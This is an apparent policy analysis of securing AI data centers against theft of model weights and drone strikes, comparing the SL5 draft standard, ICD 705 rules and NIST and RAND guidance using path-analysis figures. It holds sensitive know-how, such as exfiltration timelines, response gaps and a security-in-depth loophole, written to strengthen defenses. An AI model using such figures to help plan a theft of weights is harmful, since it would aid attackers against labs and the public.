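If 10,000 fake customers each receive 10 megabytes a day and a tenth of that can hide stolen data, the 2-terabyte file takes 200 days to steal. Compressing the file 16-fold shortens this to 12.5 days, and compressing it 100-fold shortens it to two days.

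Responding is easier here than at a fence because nobody has to travel. If it takes ten minutes to confirm an alarm and disconnect the cable, the critical detection point for the uncompressed file at 1 gigabit per second comes when about 96 percent of it has left. This assumes, as Brown and colleagues do, that an incomplete file is worth little to the thief. With 100-fold compression, the entire theft takes 160 seconds, so disconnecting the cable comes too late even if the alarm occurs at the start of the transfer.

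How low the limit can go depends on what the site does. To make the theft take a year despite 100-fold compression, the owner would have to limit the whole site to about 5 kilobits, or roughly 100 words of plain text, a second. A small research team might manage with that, but a public service could not. The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work.

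Both groups may be right about different sites. The SL5 draft is mainly for laboratories that use their best models internally to automate research, and it assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. It suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests letting the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the user.

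The network limit doesn't affect someone who carries the data out. A thief who spends ten minutes getting in, taking a 2-terabyte drive and leaving moves the data at about 27 gigabits per second, some 2,700 times as fast as the slow connection. The limit therefore makes searches at the exit more important. The draft makes those searches harder by requiring staff to move large files between sites on encrypted drives, so guards will need a way to tell an authorized delivery from a theft.

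It also does not protect small secrets. At 10 megabits per second, a one-megabyte document leaves in less than a second, and an encryption key in far less. RAND says that signals leaking from equipment, such as electromagnetic emissions, probably carry too little information to reveal a whole set of weights but could reveal the key.

### Erasing the keys

If the encryption is sound, a thief cannot read a stolen drive without its keys. Encryption therefore creates an exception to the rule that late detection recovers nothing. If the owner discovers the theft before the thief has the keys, staff can encrypt the remaining copies with new keys and destroy every copy of the old ones, so that the stolen drive stays unreadable.

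RAND cautions that encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker with physical access. An intruder might leave a device that records keys or passwords the next time an authorized person uses the machine. Encrypting the drives also doesn't protect the unencrypted weights in working memory.

The SL5 draft therefore calls for chips that detect physical tampering, and says the response may include erasing sensitive data. It leaves the choice of mechanism to the owner. Treating erasure as the response function of a physical protection system is another inference, but erasure could be valuable given the numbers at the data hall.

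Against a dishonest technician, EASI gave a P_I of only 0.11, because the sensor at the storage usually triggered too late for the responders to interrupt the theft. If the same sensor erased the keys immediately, the response time would be almost zero, and the chance of defeating the theft would equal the sensor's 0.9 chance of detecting it. Against outsiders on the front path, the chance of defeating the theft would also be at least 0.9, even if the guards never arrived.

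Erasure also works against attackers the guards could not defeat. RAND gives the example of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centers and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. P_N against an army is close to zero, but soldiers who capture locked drives may still leave without usable weights.

Erasing keys immediately leaves no time for an operator to assess the alarm, so a false alarm also destroys keys. If each of 100 racks has a tamper sensor that gives two false alarms a year, the owner will lose some keys 200 times a year. Requiring two different sensors to respond would prevent most of these losses, but the system would also miss more real tampering.

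Erasure also gives saboteurs a new opportunity, because someone who can't steal the weights might shake a rack to make the protection system erase the keys. The owner can keep spare keys elsewhere, but a thief may then look for those. RAND's benchmark for its highest level includes a policy that nobody can recover lost keys by another route. This is a sensible defense against theft, but the owner then needs another copy of the weights, encrypted with different keys, in a place the same attacker can't reach.

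Erasure can't affect a copy that has already left the data center. It also does nothing if the technician is allowed to remove drives and the system treats the removal as a repair. Other measures still have to catch insiders and slow thefts over the network.

### Strikes from outside the fence

Several attacks on data centers in 2026 used drones rather than intruders. In early March, Iranian drones began striking facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in retaliation for a US and Israeli military campaign. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that drones hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates directly. In Bahrain, a drone came down close enough to a site to damage it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to put out fires did more damage.

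AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are meant to fail separately. A second zone in Bahrain was disrupted in April, and the whole region went offline. On September 15, AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. The damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its redundancy to withstand. AWS said that most customers had already moved elsewhere, some using backups.

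In October, Ukrainian drones struck three of the six data centers of Yandex, a Russian technology company. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the first strike started a fire in Sasovo on the night of October 7, the second damaged part of a site in Kaluga on October 9, and the third shut down a site in Vladimir that weekend. President Zelensky called the strikes retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, at least six of which had been damaged in late September.

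The sites in Sasovo and Vladimir housed the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reported on October 12 that the supercomputers' fate was uncertain. It also described failures far from the sites: customers couldn't reach their money, and an airport's website and glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes had problems. These reports show that states will attack data centers during a war, including ones used for AI, so an owner can't dismiss the threat as hypothetical. Nothing in them suggests that anyone stole weights.

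The IAEA's 2025 evaluation guidance doesn't explicitly cover such attacks, and path analysis is of little use against them. A drone bypasses the fence and doors, so sensors and barriers along those paths neither detect nor delay it. If radar detected a drone 10 kilometers away, flying at 50 meters per second, it would arrive in 200 seconds. The guards couldn't reach the hall in that time, and they could do little if they were already there.

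Air defense is the nearest equivalent of a response force. If it stops each drone with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it stops all of a group of ten only 11 percent of the time. A group can also use up the defenders' ammunition. A company probably can't provide this defense alone. After the October strikes, Russia's digital ministry began talks with the Defense Ministry about protecting Yandex's sites.

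Owners therefore have to think more about what happens after a hit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published that month, calls data centers highly vulnerable because of their physical nature, but says that governments and companies can reduce the risk. In the risk equation, much of what a company can do on its own reduces C, the consequence, rather than raising P_E.

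Hardening is one option. Cawley (2026) reports in *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* that Russia was considering camouflage for its data centers and perhaps moving them underground. A stronger roof over the machines is not enough by itself. The AWS sites lost power and suffered water damage, and a strike that missed one of them still damaged it. A hardened hall could survive an explosion and still shut down if its generators and cooling equipment stand outside.

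### More sites, and more places to steal from

Dispersal protects against strikes because the owner needs only one copy of the weights to survive. Unfortunately, a thief also needs only one. Suppose that during a war each site has a 30 percent chance of being destroyed, and that separate attempts to steal weights each have a 10 percent chance of success. If attackers try every site once and all the outcomes are independent, the two risks move in opposite directions:

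| Sites with a usable copy | Chance that every copy is destroyed | Chance that thieves get at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.41 |

The figures in the theft column may be too low. If the new site is a rented hall with fewer guards, thieves can go straight there, and the company's most vulnerable path runs through it. The SL5 draft requires every facility on the protected network to meet its requirements. This reduces the problem but makes each additional site expensive.

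The figures in the destruction column may also be far too low, because strikes aren't independent. Suppose a region with three sites has a one-in-three chance of a war that would destroy each site with probability 0.9, and the sites face no risk otherwise. Each site still has a 30 percent chance of destruction, but the chance of losing all three is 0.24 instead of 0.027. Bahrain's experience fits this pattern. Yandex advised its cloud customers to consider other recovery plans instead of relying only on switching between parts of its infrastructure. Distance between sites and different political circumstances probably matter more than the number of buildings.

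An owner can reduce the conflict by treating preserving the weights and keeping the model running as separate aims. A backup that isn't used to run the model can stay encrypted and offline, with its keys stored elsewhere. Thieves would then have to steal both the backup and the keys to get usable weights from it. The backup site also doesn't need thousands of chips or much power. This protects the investment in training the model at little extra risk of theft. The owner should occasionally test that the backup and its keys still work, although each test briefly exposes them.

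Keeping the model running is harder, because every site that takes over needs the chips and has to load unencrypted weights into their memory. Each site also needs spare capacity. If six equal sites share the work and one is destroyed, the load on each of the others rises by 20 percent. If three are destroyed, it doubles, so to prepare for that loss the owner would have to leave half the capacity idle in normal times. Some owners may decide to let less important services fail and reserve the remaining chips for the more important ones.

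The choice depends on whether theft or a long outage would be worse. A company that sells access to a model may fear a long outage more than a small increase in the chance of theft, and so choose several active sites. If a stolen model could help the thief build dangerous weapons, a government might prefer one well-defended active site and an encrypted backup far away, even though a single strike could then stop the service for months.

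## Security standards for AI data centers compared with performance-based evaluation

The SL5 draft also has detailed rules for the building and its staff. Most are prescriptive, specifying walls, doors and background checks. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This first version, from March 2026, therefore focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as construction and chip design.

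### Rooms built like intelligence facilities

The draft takes its construction rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which covers sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where US agencies and their contractors handle intelligence secrets. The draft's equivalent of a SCIF is a "Red Zone". Every machine that can reach the protected network must be in a Red Zone, including researchers' terminals in an office in another city.

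The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous, soundproofed barrier. The draft prohibits windows unless a safety code requires them, and pipes and ducts must not leave gaps. Alarm sensors cover every entry point and the space inside. Outer layers, such as fences and controlled areas, give staff a chance to notice intruders before they reach the room.

Computers also give off faint radio and power-line signals that can reveal what they are processing. The countermeasures, code-named TEMPEST, include shielding around the room, filtered power and a ban on wireless devices. Racks that run the most sensitive models need their own shielding. The requirement is to weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power, but Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need that much.

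The US government has recently tightened its own rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), a government specialist decided whether a SCIF needed radio shielding. The lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) write in *Leasing SCIF Space* that a 2025 update made shielding part of the basic structure, and they call it the largest change since 2010. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade group, reports that all SCIFs in the United States have until the end of 2028 to meet Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705.

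The SL5 draft still cites the 2020 edition of the specifications, so a builder who followed its references might finish a data center that the government would no longer accredit. However, Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to need an updated ICD 705 and additions for data centers. One of them, Luis Cosio, was due to present such an addition, called AI705, at a July workshop, according to the program from NIST (2026), the US standards agency.

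### Entry doors, pairs and vetting

Every entrance to a Red Zone has a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect anyone following an authorized person in. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian, someone cleared to the highest of five sensitivity levels.

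The checks and obligations increase with the level. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. From the third level, employees report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they also give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their references. Custodians also accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on where they work afterward. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

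These rules may be hard to apply in a research laboratory. Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort, but researchers' terminals are also in Red Zones. A laboratory with 200 researchers would have to either clear them all as custodians, which defeats the purpose of having few custodians, or escort them all day. A later version could avoid this by setting different entry rules for offices and for the rooms that hold the weights.

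The two-person rule also needs clarifying. If it requires two people to be inside even when there is no work to do, each Red Zone needs nine or ten employees just to fill the two positions around the clock.

Thiergart and colleagues are not sure whether a private company can vet people well enough, because it can check their answers only against sources it can legally use. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legislation. They also ask whether the planned monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois, and how to screen people who are not US citizens.

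### Five minutes or fifteen

The draft requires responders to answer an alarm within 5 minutes if a site uses open storage, where secret material is accessible outside containers. The limit is 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock the material in government-approved containers whenever the room is unoccupied.

The data hall's responders already take 300 seconds (5 minutes). The table shows P_I if they take 15 minutes instead, with the standard deviation still 30 percent of each time.

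| Average response | Delay added by a locked container | P_I, front path | P_I, dock path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | None | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 15 minutes | None | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Without a container, thieves need at most six and a half minutes, so responders who take 15 minutes almost never catch them. A container that takes another 10 minutes to open brings the chance of catching them on the most vulnerable path back to its original 0.50. On the front path, the chance recovers only to 0.57, below its original 0.69, because longer times also vary more, so responders are more often late even after an early alarm.

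The table uses the limits as averages. If responders must nearly always arrive within five minutes, their average arrival time has to be shorter than that, and P_I would be higher than the first row shows.

A running data hall resembles open storage. Staff can't lock the weights in a safe at night because the model needs them to run, and the copy in the chips' working memory is unencrypted. *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, has a separate category for facilities staffed around the clock. A data hall might fit that category too, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's specifications also set a five-minute response time for such facilities abroad. An offline backup can be in closed storage, since a few encrypted drives fit in a safe.

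An owner might argue that encryption and chips that erase their keys can replace a container. The specifications allow an official to approve an unusual measure if someone can verify that it protects at least as well as the standard one. However, the official can't approve untested equipment in place of some tested equipment, such as certain combination locks. Erasing keys within a second could protect the weights better than a safe, but the owner should have to show this with tests.

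The US specifications contain an exception that would be dangerous at the data hall. They extend the response limit for open storage from five minutes to 15 if the site has "security in depth", and a fenced compound with a controlled gate can qualify if the official agrees. The SL5 draft requires similar outer layers and neither repeats the exception nor rules it out. The data hall has a fence and a gate, so it could qualify, but the fence takes only 10 seconds to climb and can't make up for responders arriving 10 minutes later. A revised draft should state that the five-minute limit applies even at sites with security in depth.

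### What a performance-based evaluation would add

Even a strict time limit leaves out most of what determines P_E. The draft doesn't specify how many responders have to arrive, what equipment they need or whether they may use force. A response within five minutes meets the limit whether one responder arrives or three, but against two thieves on the front path, the simple engagement model gives a P_E of 0.12 for one responder and 0.54 for three.

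The specifications are similarly incomplete about delay. For open storage without outer layers, they suggest a wall reinforced with metal mesh or plywood. They recommend the same walls abroad, where the perimeter has to resist forced entry for five minutes. An evaluator would ask which tools the intruders are assumed to use in those five minutes, then have a team with the official adversary's equipment test a copy of the wall. The evaluator would also check whether an alarm detects intruders before they reach the wall, because the wall's delay helps responders only once they have been alerted.

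Some measures may improve security more than the draft standard suggests. The draft requires mantraps as a measure against tailgating but sets no minimum delay for them. If the data hall's owner converts the hall door into a mantrap whose second door delays thieves by another 60 seconds, the probability of interruption (P_I) rises from 0.69 to 0.84 on the front path and from 0.50 to 0.70 on the dock path.

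A mantrap can also slow the responders. If three of them must pass through it one at a time, taking 20 seconds each, the last arrives a minute later than planned. Without the extra door's delay, that would reduce P_I on the front path to 0.50. A force-on-force exercise would reveal this problem, but a drawing or checklist probably would not.

Path analysis can't estimate how much an eavesdropper could learn from radio signals outside the building, but a technician can measure whether a rack weakens those signals by 100 decibels. ICD 705 is also well suited to detecting secret entry. ODNI wants SCIF walls to show visible evidence if anyone has broken through, so that the owner can know to search for hidden devices. It therefore makes sense to keep the construction rules and add an evaluation of whether responders would stop a theft in time.

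*Applying STPA* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides that lists a contact at RAND, describes another way to get from goals to a design. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from losses the owner can't accept and works back to the decisions and controls that could lead to them. Comer and Young applied it to an AI data center threatened by a state, and report that considering what users needed settled some security debates. The analysis required subject experts and a facilitator, so it can't quickly replace a standard.

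### RAND's inference centers and NIST's draft

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes data centers used only to run finished models, not to train them. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. For the most critical components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the design meets its specification.

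RAND says that organizations can build such centers now with proven technology, although its 2024 report concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable. The two findings are compatible because the new design is heavily restricted, with fixed software, limited connections and access for only a few people. It would not suit a laboratory that changes its code every day. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

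Having fewer people on site reduces the number of potential insiders, but also the number of people who could notice an intruder. If the nearest responders are 15 minutes away, thieves could still carry out a rack even if the data diode has been proven to work. The proof covers one component under stated assumptions, much like a test result for a single sensor, so an evaluator would still have to calculate P_I for the building.

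NIST published its first draft guidance on AI data centers in July. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, compare these sites with scientific supercomputers and divide their computing systems into zones for computation, storage, access and management. They recommend continuous checks on every user and device, detailed logs, and human approval for actions with serious consequences. They count AI agents as potential insiders because agents can act on their own.

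NIST's draft SP 800-239 leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the staff, the supply chain, and the systems that control power and cooling. A site could therefore follow every recommendation in the draft without knowing how long its doors would delay an intruder. NIST took comments on the draft until September 25 and plans to cover the omitted areas in a related project. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centers lack established standards.

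The program of the July workshop gives some idea of what may follow. Besides AI705, it lists talks on a RAND standard for Security Level 3 and a framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as well as a discussion of buildings, power and staff. NIST's announcement, *Securing AI Data Center*, describes the workshop as part of the agency's work on secure data center standards.

### Can a company certify itself?

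An official from outside the project accredits a SCIF. This official approves the design before construction starts. A site security manager then supervises the work and reports any violations to the official within three business days. According to ODNI's *ICS 705-2*, the final letter states that the facility has been inspected and certified, and lists every approved waiver, including when the site is due to meet the waived standard.

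The SL5 draft gives the official's job to the company's chief security officer or the site security manager. A site security manager could then be responsible for both building the room correctly and deciding whether it meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, and what that implies for a site's actual security.

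Self-certification may be unreliable because the manager's employer loses money every week the hall stands empty, and nobody outside the company would know about a waiver. Y-12 looked like one of the better sites in the US weapons complex partly because of its contractors' own assessments. Self-certification is still better than no inspection, and a careful manager will find many faults. But customers and governments would have little basis for telling that manager's certificate from a careless manager's.

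Government accreditation is also limited, because the accrediting official checks a room against specifications and the accreditation letter doesn't include a P_I. An independent inspector who approved the 15-minute response at the data hall would have followed the US rules correctly and still left the hall almost undefended against the thieves in the example. A site that holds the weights of a frontier model probably needs both independent inspection and performance testing, because they solve different problems.

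### Who should define the threat, test the sites and pay

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, considers four ways to set and check security standards: government enforcement, authorization for federal use, industry certification, and self-regulation.

The strongest case for government involvement is in defining the threat. A company can't see most of the intelligence about foreign states, and it has a financial reason to plan for a weaker adversary. The SL5 draft's description of the adversary is also too vague to serve as a design basis threat. A government could specify, for example, six attackers with particular tools and one insider, and accept responsibility for anything stronger. Companies would have to help define the threat because they know how data centers work. The history of the NRC's design basis threat suggests keeping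 the estimate of what attackers can do separate from the decision about what companies can afford.

Companies could run cheap, frequent tests of sensors and staff themselves, but an outside team should choose the scenarios for full exercises and play the attackers. Industry certification would probably be quicker to set up than a new regulator, but the site pays the certifier, who may worry about losing the customer.

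Authorization for federal use gives the government leverage without a new regulator. ICD 705 already works this way, since contractors who don't comply risk losing their accreditation and then their contracts, as Stolley and colleagues warn. But it gives no leverage over a laboratory that uses its best model only for its own research, which is the case the SL5 draft is mainly meant to address.

It is complicated to decide who should pay for security because the company that owns the model may not own the building. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary of NIST's draft, says that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, model owners and users, but focuses more on operators when discussing specific measures.

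Suppose a theft would cost the model's owner $1 billion, the landlord $10 million in lost business, and the public $10 billion if the thief misuses the model. An upgrade that lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points is worth $50 million to the owner, $500,000 to the landlord and $500 million to the public. If it costs $20 million, the landlord won't buy it on its own, but the owner should be willing to pay for it through the rent. If it costs $200 million, neither company will buy it, although the public would benefit. That is an argument for requiring the upgrade by law or funding it with public money, depending on who the government thinks should bear the cost.

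Companies also can't buy every kind of protection. Private guards in the United States generally have much less legal authority than police, so a site that needs people to fight trained attackers may have to rely on an agreement with the police or a federal agency. Drones are a harder problem because US law generally treats them as aircraft, which makes it a crime to destroy one, and also prohibits private jamming of radio signals. An owner can strengthen the roof and install cameras that detect drones, but shooting drones down is mostly a job for the state. The 2026 strikes on data centers are a reason to agree beforehand on who would do it.

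### Phased standards and critical-infrastructure status

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US policy institute IAPS, warns that the data centers now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Drawing on input from 21 experts, it proposes a phased standard that starts from current best practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also recommends starting from a proven baseline and adding requirements for AI. It found that existing data center standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals, except at classified sites.

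A phased standard would give builders something to follow now, but they might meet the first phase with buildings that can't be upgraded to the next. ODNI warns that radio shielding costs significantly more after construction, and Stolley and colleagues say that converting an existing SCIF may cost more than rebuilding it. The first phase should therefore include whatever is hard to change later. The SL5 draft takes this approach with walls and chips. A performance-based evaluation would add the position of the responders' room, the distance between the fence and the hall, and space for another door. Guard training and alarm procedures can wait for a later phase, because a site can change them in months.

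The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. It argues for protecting the sector as a whole, with closer cooperation between government and companies, shared threat information and more research on infrastructure security. This could help define the threat, since owners would have a clearer route to warnings from intelligence agencies. But designation alone wouldn't set a required P_E, establish inspections or place air defenses near a data center. Congress or an agency would have to do that separately.

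American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (June 2026), a report on physical attacks against data centers, recommends that Congress replace the various state and sector rules with a single streamlined federal framework. The framework is meant to improve security and remove barriers to building more data centers. One approved design could serve both aims if it replaced several separate reviews, but if a secure site takes longer to build, Congress would have to decide which aim to put first.

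### Objections about cost, speed and secrecy

AI companies compete to bring computing power into use quickly, so delay may cost them more than construction. Stolley and colleagues report that accreditation of a SCIF typically takes 12 to 18 months and may take longer as demand grows. If a data hall earns $5 million a day, waiting a year for approval costs about $1.8 billion. A site that hadn't started early would also miss the SL5 Task Force's six-month goal.

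Much of this wait is avoidable. The US specifications call for builders to agree on security plans with the accrediting official before they design the building or order materials, so the review can take place alongside construction. A company that builds ten similar halls could have the design evaluated once and then test each hall for differences. Path analysis is quick, and the calculations for the data hall fit in a spreadsheet. Barrier tests and exercises take longer, but a company can test a copy of a door while builders lay the foundations.

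Cost is a better objection to applying the strictest rules everywhere. Theft would do little harm at a hall that runs an old model or one whose weights are already public, though the hall may still need protection against sabotage. The SL5 draft partly allows for this by letting requirements depend on which threats the owner is worried about. A performance-based evaluation can also save money. At the data hall, 60 seconds of delay at the storage improved protection far more than a perfect sensor there, which a checklist might have required.

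Secrecy helps protect a site but makes it harder for outsiders to judge its security. Companies reasonably fear that attackers could learn from a published test result where to attack, or that competitors could learn how a hall is laid out. ICD 705 is a partial model, because its standards are public while the plans of each facility are protected. The NRC likewise publishes the number of exercises that plants fail but keeps secret the details of the threat they must be able to defend against.

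Because there are only a few frontier AI sites, even totals can expose weak ones. If a regulator reports that one of the four data centers it tested failed, attackers may be able to guess which. The regulator could delay publication until the site has fixed the problem, or combine several years of results. It could also give the full results to a legislative committee and to auditors with security clearances, who could check whether the official threat and the pass mark had been weakened to suit the companies.
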